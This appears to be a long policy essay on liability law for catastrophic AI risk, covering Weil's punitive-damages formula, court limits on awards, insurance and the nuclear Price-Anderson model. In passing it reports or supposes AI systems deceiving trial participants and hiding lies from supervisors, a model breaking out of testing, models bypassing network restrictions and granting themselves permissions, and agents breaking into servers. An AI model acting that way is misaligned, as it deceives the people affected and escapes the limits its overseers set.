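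## Punitive damages for the disaster that did not happen

A court order does not make a developer pay for danger it has already created. Gabriel Weil's proposal for punitive damages would, but it depends on an economic theory that American courts have not adopted.

### Making up for the cases that get away

Economists have a reason for making some defendants pay more than the harm they caused. Suppose a factory's leaks each do $100,000 of damage, but victims trace only one leak in four to the factory. If the factory pays $100,000 for each traced leak, it pays an average of $25,000 per leak, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that to prevent one. If it pays $400,000 for each traced leak, the average rises to $100,000, which equals the harm. Under this rule, total damages equal the harm divided by the chance that a court will hold the defendant liable. The amount above ordinary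 compensation, $300,000 in this example, is punitive damages.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. Calandrillo (2012) accepts that the defendant's wickedness should therefore not matter, a consequence many judges would dislike. A company that escaped earlier claims by pure luck should pay extra even if its conduct was not outrageous. Enormous awards merely for offensive behavior can make companies too cautious and push up prices.

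This rule cannot be applied to the risks that Weil calls uninsurable, such as human extinction, because it requires dividing by the chance that a court will hold the developer liable, which is zero. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) therefore proposes adding the larger harm, discounted by its probability, to the damages awarded in lawsuits over smaller harms.

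### Weil's formula

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages owed to one plaintiff:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm for which no court could make the developer pay. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. The ratio CP/CT therefore divides the catastrophic risk, N, among plaintiffs in proportion to their injuries.

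EP and EA are what Weil, borrowing from economics, calls elasticities. They measure how far preventing the small harm would also prevent the large one. EP is the elasticity for this plaintiff's injury, and EA is the average across all the injuries that courts could compensate. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent.

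Suppose a system that runs clinical trials might hurt people by deceiving them into taking part or by miscalculating their doses, and the developer expects $25 million of harm from each. Making the system honest would do a lot to prevent a catastrophe, so deception gets an elasticity of 1. Correcting its arithmetic would do little, so dosing errors get 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6, and the formula assigns five-sixths of N to victims of deception and one-sixth to victims of dosing errors.

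N is the risk at the time the developer trained or deployed the system, as a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated it. After an accident the developer will probably withdraw the system, which removes most of the remaining danger but does not lower N. Evaluators also should not raise their estimate just because the accident happened. Weil was slightly less strict when he spoke to Filan, saying that how a system failed can help show what its developer should have known.

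To estimate N, Weil would have evaluators list specific ways the system could cause a catastrophe. For each, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that it would do it if capable. They would then multiply these chances by the harm and add up the results, which gives a minimum because the list will be incomplete. Evaluators could also consider whether the system seeks power, resists shutdown or colludes with other AI systems.

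### An illustrative award

Suppose deploying a system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing all eight billion. These illustrative probabilities come from an example Weil gave Filan, and nobody has measured them for a real system. If each life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, a million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of that is an expected loss of $1 billion. Extinction is a loss of $80,000 trillion, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion. N is the sum of the two expected losses, $81 billion.

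Now suppose that the only smaller failure anyone could sue over is one like case D, in which 250 trial participants suffer $200,000 of harm each. Suppose also that the developer should have estimated a 50% chance of this failure. The participants' losses total $50 million, but the expected loss beforehand was $25 million, so CP divided by CT is 2 for the whole group. The elasticities cancel because there is only one kind of injury. The punitive award is twice N, or $162 billion, which gives each participant $648 million. The doubling makes up for the 50% chance that the failure never happens and the developer pays nothing.

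Weil's post defines CT as expected harm but later suggests, somewhat inconsistently, estimating it from the harm the system has actually done. That estimate would make the award $81 billion. A developer with a 50% chance of owing it would pay $40.5 billion on average, half of what Weil's theory requires.

Extinction accounts for nearly 99 percent of N in this example, and existing law may give it no value. In almost every state, a dead person's family can sue for their own losses, but nobody can sue for the value of the life to the person who died. Weil points out that by this logic, damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero, because it would leave no grieving relatives. He does not expect judges to apply the rule so literally, but he wants legislatures to change it.

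### What courts allow now

Under current law, the 250 participants would probably get no punitive damages. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, though malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have personally taken part in the conduct or approved it. Merely testing too little doesn't meet this standard, however great the danger was.

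Constitutional due process also limits awards against companies that do meet the standard. The most helpful precedent for Weil is *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), in which the US Supreme Court upheld an award based largely on harm that never happened. TXO, an oil company, had acquired drilling rights from Alliance for 22 percent of the revenue. It then paid $6,000 for a deed it knew was worthless and used it to challenge Alliance's ownership, hoping to reduce the royalties. Alliance lost only the $19,000 it spent defending the lawsuit. A West Virginia jury added $10 million in punitive damages, 526 times as much.

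Three justices reasoned that the scheme could have cost Alliance millions in royalties if it had worked. They quoted a West Virginia court's example, in which a jury could award thousands of dollars in punitive damages against a man who fires a gun into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses.

The gunman looks a lot like a developer whose misaligned system happens to do little damage. But only those three justices endorsed this reasoning about the size of the award, and TXO had cheated on purpose. The potential loss they emphasised would also have fallen on Alliance, a party to the case, rather than on people outside it.

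The Supreme Court has since become stricter. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the buyer of a new car learned that BMW had repainted it before the sale. A jury put his loss at $4,000, and Alabama's highest court allowed $2 million in punitive damages. The justices struck the award down and gave courts three things to consider in later cases: how reprehensible the conduct was, whether the award is reasonable given the actual and potential harm to the plaintiff, and what penalties the law provides for similar conduct.

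In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an award of $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that few awards would be constitutional if the ratio of punitive damages to compensation was far above single digits. With $50 million of actual harm, a nine-to-one ratio would allow $450 million in punitive damages, less than 0.3 percent of the $162 billion in the example. The Court added that when compensation is already substantial, punitive damages may be limited to an equal amount, which here would be $50 million.

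The biggest obstacle for Weil is *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007). Jesse Williams, a longtime Marlboro smoker, died of lung cancer. His widow won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked jurors to think about how many others like him there had been in Oregon. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that jurors may not punish a company for injuring people who are not part of the case. It reasoned that the company cannot defend itself against those people's claims, and that jurors would have to guess how many victims there were and how badly they suffered. When jurors set the amount, the only potential harm they may consider is harm to the plaintiff, but they may treat danger to the public as evidence that the company behaved especially badly.

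Nearly all of Weil's award is for potential harm to strangers. Each participant faced a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of losing a life valued at $10 million, which comes to $10, and the smaller catastrophe adds about 13 cents. The total for all 250 participants is roughly $2,500. *TXO* would help them more if the drug could have killed them, because they themselves would have been in danger. But then their claim would be about a dangerous drug, not a system that might have harmed everyone.

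These limits are somewhat flexible. Oregon's courts upheld the full award to Williams's widow a second time, and in 2009 the Supreme Court let it stand, although it was about 97 times her compensation. The award in the example is 3,240 times the participants' compensation, and the developer may not have been malicious or even careless. No court could use *TXO* to uphold that award without overturning much of what the Supreme Court has said since.

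### Could legislators do it?

A state legislature could abolish the requirement of malice or recklessness, but recent history suggests it won't. Nineteen states have reduced punitive damages through caps and ratios since the 1980s, according to *Punitive Damages: From Myth to Theory*. Weil says legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, but he thinks his proposal might look moderate to politicians considering a ban on large models. He was still promoting it in February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk on it.

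A statute would have some constitutional advantages over a judge's decision. Due process entitles defendants to fair notice of how severe a penalty may be, and a statutory formula would give developers that notice before deployment. A statute could also guarantee developers a hearing on the size of the risk. That would partly answer the Court's concern in *Williams*, because the developer would contest one estimate about its own system instead of the unknown claims of thousands of smokers.

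Legislators could also set a large civil penalty for creating an uninsurable risk, since courts compare punitive awards with the civil penalties for similar conduct. Today that comparison would hurt a plaintiff, because California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

But due process limits what a statute can authorise. Even if a law set a clear formula, courts would probably strike it down if it let 250 people collect $162 billion for dangers to the rest of humanity. Legislators would do better to have the government collect the money, because the government can represent everyone the developer endangered. The developer could then invoke the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines, meaning fines grossly disproportionate to the offence. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that this ban does not apply to punitive damages in a private lawsuit where the government gets no share.

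### Putting a number on the risk

A jury that had never heard of AI alignment would have to decide whether a system had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) gives some reason to worry about how juries set damages even in much easier cases. Participants largely agreed about how outrageous a company's behaviour was, but turned that judgement into very different sums of money.

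Weil replies that jurors already hear experts for both sides and set damages for pain, which is also hard to measure. He also argues that individual juries don't need to be accurate. If their errors balance out, with some awarding too much and others too little, a developer will still expect to pay about the right amount.

Random errors by juries probably would not balance out. Appeal courts have to review the size of punitive awards afresh, and they reduce those that are too high but rarely raise those that are too low. Bankruptcy also reduces what developers pay on the highest awards. Developers would therefore expect to pay less than the harm they risk. Unpredictability is also harmful in itself. Rhee argues in *A financial economic theory of punitive damages* that the main trouble with punitive damages is the occasional enormous award, which nobody can predict and which can put a company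 in financial distress.

Disagreement among experts adds to the problem, because the award is proportional to N. Suppose the plaintiffs' expert puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and the developer's expert puts it at one in a billion. The part of the award that reflects extinction would be $160 billion under the first estimate and $160 million under the second. Weil replies that jurors would be judging one system, which is a narrower matter than the future of AI, and would only have to pick an estimate that a reasonable person could have reached. He adds that a regulator has a harder task, because it needs to know which precautions to require as well as how large the risk is.

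His second reply is only partly right. A regulator can require companies to run hacking tests on isolated machines without knowing whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a million or one in a billion, because preventing ordinary break-ins is enough to justify isolation. But a jury applying Weil's formula has to estimate that chance.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a formula that would leave jurors less discretion. They would count how many warning signs on a list applied to the AI system, and the award would grow with the count. Weil told Filan that this was fairly arbitrary because it gives every sign the same weight, and because some signs, such as whether a system is improving itself, have no yes-or-no answer. Weil would welcome a simpler formula than his own if someone found one that tracked the risk.

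Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, would take the estimate away from juries. He doubts that small harms reliably linked to catastrophic ones will be easy to find, and he expects courts' estimates of the link to be improvised and erratic. Developers might then decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than good safety research. He proposes instead that the government charge each developer a fee before it trains a large model and then cover the risks that nobody can insure.

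The fee would depend on a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Using a method called Bayesian Truth Serum, the government would pay respondents more if their answer was more common than the group had predicted. Under certain assumptions, this makes honesty the best strategy for respondents who expect most others to be honest. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so the government could ignore each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

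Trout's fee has two advantages over Weil's awards, because a developer would know the cost before training began and would pay it whether or not a smaller accident happened. But setting the fee requires the same estimate that jurors would struggle to make. Rewarding honest answers in a survey does not make respondents well informed, and nobody can check a forecast of extinction against the outcome. Trout accepts that the survey method needs more testing.

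### Who should get the money

It is hard to explain why someone with $200,000 of injuries should receive $648 million for a danger she shared with everyone alive. Critics call even far smaller punitive awards windfalls. Some states have passed split-recovery statutes, under which the government takes part of the award. *Resilience, Retribution, and Punitive Damages* likens these to an extremely high tax. At the time of the Williams case, Oregon sent 60 percent of each punitive award to a fund for crime victims.

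The law professor Catherine Sharkey gave a fuller justification for such funds in "Punitive Damages as Societal Damages" (2003). She argued that part of a punitive award can compensate people whom the defendant injured in the same way but who never sued, and that this money should go to them rather than to the plaintiff. Weil would also direct part of the award away from the plaintiff, but after a catastrophe that didn't happen there are no other victims to pay. He suggests an AI safety fund, so the money would go towards preventing the next failure.

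A fund would solve the windfall problem but give participants a reason to settle. Suppose each participant keeps 1 percent of her $648 million, or about $6.5 million, and the rest goes to the fund. If the developer offers her $10 million to settle before the verdict, she is better off accepting. If all 250 participants accept the same offer, the developer pays a total of $2.5 billion instead of $162 billion, and the fund gets nothing. Legislators could prevent this by giving the fund a share of settlements or a right to object to them.

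### When the award is too large to pay

Few developers could pay $162 billion, which is about 16 times the largest insurance policies Weil knows of. The award would be lower if smaller failures were more common. If the developer expected ten failures of this size, the award for each would be $8.1 billion.

Weil's formula has a particular problem when the award is more than anyone can pay. Suppose the company in the example phones a sample of volunteers to check what the system has told them. This cuts the chance of the incident from one half to one in twenty but leaves the system just as deceptive. On paper, it does not reduce the company's expected punitive damages, because the formula raises the award to $1.62 trillion, and a one-in-twenty chance of owing that is still an expected $81 billion.

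In practice, a company that could pay at most $100 billion would cut its expected payment from $50 billion to $5 billion by catching the lies about the trial, without making the system any safer in other settings. If the phone calls prevented the incident entirely, it would owe no punitive damages even in theory. Weil acknowledges that companies might fix the small failures they could be sued over and leave the larger risk in place.

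### Applying this to cases D, A and C

In case D, the participants' chance of punitive damages under present law depends on what senior people knew. If a director at the company running the trial had read reports that the system was lying to participants and had let it continue, jurors could find that she consciously disregarded their safety. Judges would then probably limit the award to nine times the participants' compensation or less. If the system hid its lies from everyone, the participants could collect compensation at most, because the system's dishonesty does not count as malice by a human manager.

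Weil's scheme would let the plaintiffs recover punitive damages without proving malice, though they would still need a claim that entitled them to compensation. The lawsuit would be mostly about N, and $162 billion could depend on whether the developer had good reason to think the system would never attempt anything larger.

In Case A, nobody outside the company has suffered a loss, so CP is zero, and so is any multiple of it. Courts award punitive damages only alongside a successful claim for some underlying wrong.

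The patients in case C also have no compensatory damages to multiply, although the agent could have killed them. If the agent entered the hospital's own computers, the hospital could sue for its engineers' time under California's computer-intrusion statute, which allows punitive damages for wilful violations committed with malice, oppression or fraud. At a ratio of nine to one, a $20,000 repair bill would support $180,000 in punitive damages. Judges sometimes accept a higher ratio when outrageous conduct causes only a small financial loss. But the patients would not be parties to the hospital's lawsuit, so after *Williams* jurors could not punish the developer directly for endangering them.

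## Limits on what a developer would pay

The $162 billion award in the last example would deter a developer only if the developer had that much to lose. People who cannot pay the damages they may come to owe are called judgment-proof. Steven Shavell's "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986) analyzes how this affects the care they take. The usual example is an uninsured driver with no savings, but a very large company can also be judgment-proof if the harm it risks exceeds what it can pay.

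A one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of harm costs other people $1 billion on average. A firm worth $100 billion cannot pay more than it is worth, so it would expect to pay only $100 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $300 million on removing the danger, although doing so would save other people more than three times that amount.

Shavell found that the problem is often milder under negligence than under strict liability, which is part of Ramakrishnan's case for keeping negligence. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs $80 million and halves the chance of disaster. Under strict liability, the firm would still have to pay if the disaster happened, so the precaution saves it only $50 million and it won't take it. Under negligence, a firm that takes the precaution has been careful and owes nothing even if the disaster happens, so the precaution saves it the full $100 million.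 This advantage disappears if courts would not have required the precaution.

### How much developers have to lose

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which AI companies a $20 billion liability would bankrupt. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each pay it without much trouble. He thought most start-ups could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $300 billion and $60 billion.

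Anthropic has since become far more valuable. The price it set for its first public share sale on 18 November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). When trading began the next day, its value rose to about $2 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). A $20 billion judgment would be 1 percent of that, and on paper Anthropic could pay even for a $1 trillion disaster.

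But a court could not collect anything close to $2 trillion. Market value depends on the profits investors expect, and they would expect much less from a company that had just caused a $1 trillion disaster. Anthropic lost $80 billion in the first half of 2026 and has promised to spend more than $450 billion on computing by 2030, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. If it went bankrupt, lenders with collateral would collect before its suppliers and the victims, who would compete for whatever was left.

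The amount victims could collect differs somewhat from the amount that would deter the company. The owners of a $2 trillion company could lose all of that value, even if most of it would vanish before a court could seize it. But after a catastrophe they would probably lose most of it even without a lawsuit, because customers would leave and governments might close the business. The threat of damages therefore deters the owners only by putting at risk what they could otherwise expect to keep.

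Trout reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover a major accident. In his view, the race for customers distorts their decisions more than the limit on what they can pay.

Shavell's model fits start-ups better. Mistral, a French developer, had a valuation of about $6 billion in 2025 and yearly revenue of about $30 million. Much of what such a company owns is algorithms, reputation and its employees' knowledge, which creditors cannot easily sell. California does not enforce non-compete clauses, so employees there can quit and join a competitor the next day. A founder who expects either to dominate the market or to fail within three years has little reason to worry about a judgment in the fifth year.

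Developers that let anyone download their models range from Meta and Alibaba to small research groups, so some could pay large damages and others almost nothing. None of them can withdraw a model once people have copied it. Ball notes that they often cannot monitor how people use it, and that users can strip out its safeguards cheaply. A developer that sells access can raise its prices to cover expected claims, or switch the system off after the first accident. A small group that gives its model away can do neither, and it may have closed by the time somebody is hurt.

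### What insurers cover now

Insurance can pay victims when the developer can't. Trout describes the policies developers are most likely to hold. One covers mistakes in professional work, such as faulty code an agent wrote for a customer. General liability insurance covers bodily injury and physical property damage. Some cyber policies might cover a security weakness that an agent created. Few of these policies mention AI, but brokers told researchers in 2025 that they expected existing policies to cover most of the AI failures seen by then, such as invented facts and copyright violations.

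Insurers have started to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI in late 2025. By the middle of 2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion does not add it to a policy, and few policyholders seem to have received one so far. The article warns policyholders to worry more about older exclusions, such as those for data loss or professional services, which an insurer could apply to an AI accident.

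Specialist AI insurance policies are filling some of the gaps, but some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. An unreleased model that broke out of a test, as OpenAI's did, would probably not be on the schedule. Other policies exclude systems whose workings the policyholder cannot explain, an exclusion that could apply to almost any large model.

Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. Standard policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer pays for a single mistake. If a policy allows $5 million per claim and one error leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays $5 million in total. Trout finds that the largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and that no company seems to have more than $20 billion of cover in total. Property and casualty insurers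 in the United States have about $1.1 trillion of capital combined, so a single $1 trillion disaster would use up nearly all of it.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that any single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry as a whole, might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that the company also said it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all.

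Anthropic has already paid part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement itself because insurance did not fully cover it (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). It has also given some indemnities (promises to cover other people's legal losses) with no upper limit.

Anthropic told investors that, for autonomous agents, the liability caps in its customer contracts might not be enforceable or adequate, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Even enforceable caps would not bind an outside firm like Hugging Face, which never signed the contract. The company also said it was unsettled whether an agent's actions are a product, a service or something else. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" and suggested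 that developers or users would be liable, though he wondered whether an innocent user should be liable for something nobody could foresee.

Lawyers put every risk they can think of into these documents, because shareholders may sue over one that the company left out. The warnings are poor evidence that a disaster is likely, but they could help a plaintiff show that the company knew of a risk. Anthropic disclosed that its models had got around network restrictions and given themselves permissions nobody had granted, so it would struggle to convince a jury later that it didn't know about such behaviour.

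### When an insurer makes a company safer

Insurance can make accidents more likely, because a company that has passed the cost to an insurer has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer can counter it by making the policyholder pay part of each loss, charging careless companies more, inspecting them, or refusing to cover them. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard; otherwise it mainly changes who pays.

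Car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash, work that no individual driver would pay for. Judson Boomhower found in 2019 that requiring oil and gas producers in Texas to carry financial cover improved environmental outcomes among small firms. Before the requirement, some of these firms could have gone bankrupt and left the state to deal with their wells.

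Trout expects insurers to add little where customers are the victims, because customers already avoid products that hurt them. He thinks insurers could do more about rare, severe accidents that hurt outsiders, such as a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before it is shut down. A developer has weak commercial reasons to prevent that kind of accident. Research into prevention costs money immediately, and competitors can copy the results. One company's disaster would also damage the reputation of the others, so each company benefits from precautions but would prefer that others pay for them.

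He proposes that the government require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, they would all use one specialised mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. Each developer would then share the cost of the others' accidents, which would give it good reason to inspect the others' work. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, because no outsider would check its risks. He also does not want a broad requirement that companies could satisfy with small, ordinary policies.

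Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he says it did not fund the article. Under his plan, a mutual with five members could not spread losses very far, and one accident might exhaust it. An insurer is also judgment-proof above its limit, so one that has promised $20 billion loses the same amount whether the disaster costs $20 billion or $1 trillion. Trout answers that precautions against the smaller catastrophe should often help with the larger one. This is plausible for precautions that contain agents, but less so for those meant to make them honest.

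Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more pessimistic in "The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance" (2025), which draws on the history of cyber insurance, where similar hopes were mostly disappointed. Cyber insurers long relied on questionnaires and had trouble finding out which precautions prevented attacks. They also competed on price, so an insurer that demanded expensive changes could lose customers to one that did not. After a breach, lawyers often kept findings out of writing, which left insurers with even less to learn from.

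Cyber insurers became stricter after heavy ransomware losses around 2020, and many began to require basic measures such as two-factor authentication. But they had thousands of claims to learn from, and an insurer of AI catastrophes might have only one.

Weil still thinks insurance should be compulsory. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (Berkman Klein Center, 2026) summarises a talk in which he proposed that the required cover rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model could help design a pathogen would need much more cover than one whose model sorts invoices. If no insurer would sell the cover, the developer could not deploy the model. The insurer would therefore have to consider whether the system should be running at all, a question Weil expects courts to avoid in negligence cases.

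According to Trout, Weil would have the insurance pay only after the developer had lost all its own assets. This limits moral hazard, but it also means that the insurer's money is at stake only in accidents large enough to ruin the developer, which are the hardest to price. Regulators would also have to measure the AI's capabilities, and a developer could save on premiums by testing for them less thoroughly. In California, public policy forbids insurers to pay punitive damages on a policyholder's behalf, so Weil's scheme would need legislators to change that.

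### The nuclear model

Congress dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power in 1957. Private companies did not want to build nuclear power stations because an accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. The Price-Anderson Act made insurance compulsory for reactor operators and capped the industry's liability.

The operator of each large reactor site now buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a small surcharge. Together the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, although Congress has promised to consider further compensation. The operator's cover also protects its suppliers and anyone else who might be liable, so victims do not have to work out which company was at fault.

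In exchange, victims get an easier claim if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides that the accident is serious enough. Operators then give up several defences, including the argument that they were not at fault, and victims have three years to sue after discovering their injury.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 was a disaster caught early. Part of a reactor core melted, but little radiation escaped. The insurers quickly set up an office nearby and paid the living expenses and lost wages of families who had left, though none had shown they were injured. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that the accident was not serious enough to remove the operator's legal defences. People who blamed the accident for their cancers lost ten test cases for lack of evidence.

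No current rule guarantees such help to the patients in case C. If a hospital moved them because an agent might cut the power, they would probably have to pay for the move themselves. A compulsory scheme for AI could cover such precautions without anyone having to decide whether risk is an injury.

Critics regard the cap on nuclear operators' liability as a subsidy, because operators do not pay for insurance against the worst accidents. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million a year for each reactor under the rules Congress adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at around $600,000. The highest estimate is more than 30 times the lowest, even though all three concern one technology with decades of operating records. Anyone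 who tried to estimate the value of a cap for AI developers would have far less data.

The pool also depends on having more than 90 reactors to charge. There are only a few leading AI developers, so each would have to promise billions to raise the same sum. Even $16 billion might not cover a bad accident. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster, including work at the plant, at roughly ten times that.

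### Bills that would limit or widen suits

Illinois' SB 3444, a bill introduced in 2026, would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion of property damage. The protection would apply if the developer had published reports on its safety, security and transparency practices and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

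Because of the threshold, a careless developer would owe damages to 50 injured people but perhaps nothing to 500. If enough of the participants in case D were seriously ill, they might lose their claims against the developer. Unlike Price-Anderson, the bill would not give victims a fund or an easier claim in return.

California's SB 813 was closer to Ball's plan to have private bodies certify developers. As Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the bill offered certified developers a defence against suits for injury and property damage. Ball's own version would cover only customers' misuse, so it would not protect the developers in the four cases, where the system itself went wrong.

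The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would make AI developers immune from suits over mistakes that professionals such as doctors and lawyers make when using AI in their work. To qualify, a developer would have to publish specified information about the model and its limits, and the immunity would not cover recklessness or fraud. A patient whose doctor relied on a bad AI diagnosis would normally have to sue the doctor. This makes sense when the doctor can check the answer, but less sense when a system hides what it is doing from the person supervising it.

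The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced that September, would instead expand developers' liability. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law, allow claims over defective designs and missing warnings, and stop developers from using contracts to waive customers' rights. States could still pass stricter laws.

Other federal proposals would override state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block most state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override those laws itself. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them, and to stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models.

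The wording of any such law would greatly affect lawsuits, even if the law never mentioned them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a heart catheter that had burst. A federal statute barred states from imposing their own "requirements" on medical devices, and the US Supreme Court held that the statute ruled out his claim because an award of damages also imposes a requirement on the manufacturer. A law that overrode state "requirements" for AI might end negligence suits in the same way unless Congress expressly preserved them. California's case against OpenAI relies on state law, as do Florida's and LASST's.

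### Should there be a cap at all?

Supporters of limits argue that companies will not invest if a single verdict could destroy them, and that 50 states with different rules make the danger impossible to assess. This was true of nuclear power in 1957, but it is hard to believe of the largest AI developers now. Anthropic gave investors 93 pages of warnings about its risks, and they still paid more than the company had expected to charge. Smaller developers have a better case, because a lawsuit they eventually win could still bankrupt them.

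A limit can also reward good behaviour, which is the main attraction of Ball's plan. With a certificate, a developer would know beforehand whether it was being careful enough, which under negligence law it learns only afterwards. But how well a limit rewards good behaviour depends on the test for qualifying. Under the Illinois bill a developer would qualify largely by publishing documents. Ball wants several certifiers to compete, partly so that they try different approaches, but developers might choose the most lenient, though his plan includes safeguards against this. A certifier's mistake could still shield a dangerous practice for years, and without lawsuits nobody outside the company would get to read the records.

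The strongest argument against a cap follows from Shavell's model. A developer already ignores any harm beyond what it can pay for, and a cap set below its assets makes it ignore more. A $16 billion cap would cut what a $2 trillion company could lose in court by more than 99 percent. In exchange for a cap, Price-Anderson required operators to insure, pay for each other's accidents and give up legal defences. None of the proposed shields includes such terms. A cap that did might leave victims of a moderately large AI accident better off than they are now, because somebody would certainly pay them.

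Claims over most failures caught early would fall well below these limits. The firm in case B might claim a few million dollars, which any leading developer could pay from a day's revenue. Anthropic, which took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Moran, could easily pay even $50 million in compensation to the participants in case D. The same sum could bankrupt a start-up that built the same recruiting system, and if the start-up's insurance policy excluded AI, the participants might collect very little.

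## Whether the prospect of lawsuits would stop a risky deployment

A leading developer could pay compensation for almost any failure caught early out of ordinary revenue. Lawsuits will stop such a company from deploying a system it has doubts about only if its executives expect something much worse than that. The argument that they would depends on seven premises:

1. People will detect AI failures and trace them to the company responsible.
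2. Somebody entitled to sue will do so.
3. Courts will set awards that reflect the risk the company took.
4. The people who decide whether to deploy will feel the cost.
5. Failures that somebody can sue over tend to come before a catastrophe.
6. Whatever prevents the small failure also makes the catastrophe less likely.
7. Courts or legislators will act soon enough to affect the decision.

A weakness in one premise reduces deterrence without necessarily ending it, but the effects of several weaknesses compound. If each of the seven premises were weak enough to remove a fifth of the company's remaining incentive to be careful, about 21 percent of the original incentive would be left.

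### Finding the company, suing it and making it pay

Failures often come to light late. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company did not at first know whose they were. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that some victims will never find out whose AI system harmed them. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may not learn that AI was involved, let alone which system.

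Hugging Face had the clearest claim over the July break-in and chose not to sue. When many people in many states each suffer a small harm, each has even less reason to sue.

Because the Constitution limits punitive damages, awards depend much more on the plaintiff's losses than on the risk the company took. The owners also cannot lose more than the company is worth. To show how far a company's interests can differ from everyone else's, Weil gave Filan the example of a deployment with an even chance of earning $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. On average, the company gains $50 billion, while everyone else loses $80 billion if each life is worth $10 million.

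Filan objected that executives may not believe in the danger, so the threat of damages would not worry them. Weil accepted this and gave the example of Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, dismissed the risk of extinction. Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous systems but estimate the danger differently. The one that most underestimates the danger will deploy first. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overvalued the prize. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, because an insurer would make its own estimate of the danger.

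### Do small failures come first?

Weil told Filan that liability can deter companies before even one small failure has happened, because they only have to expect failures they could be sued over. If they then take enough care, nobody gets hurt and no court awards damages. Filan thought ten cases would still be better than one, since juries vary and some victims never sue. Weil agreed, "at the risk of seeming callous" about the people who would be hurt.

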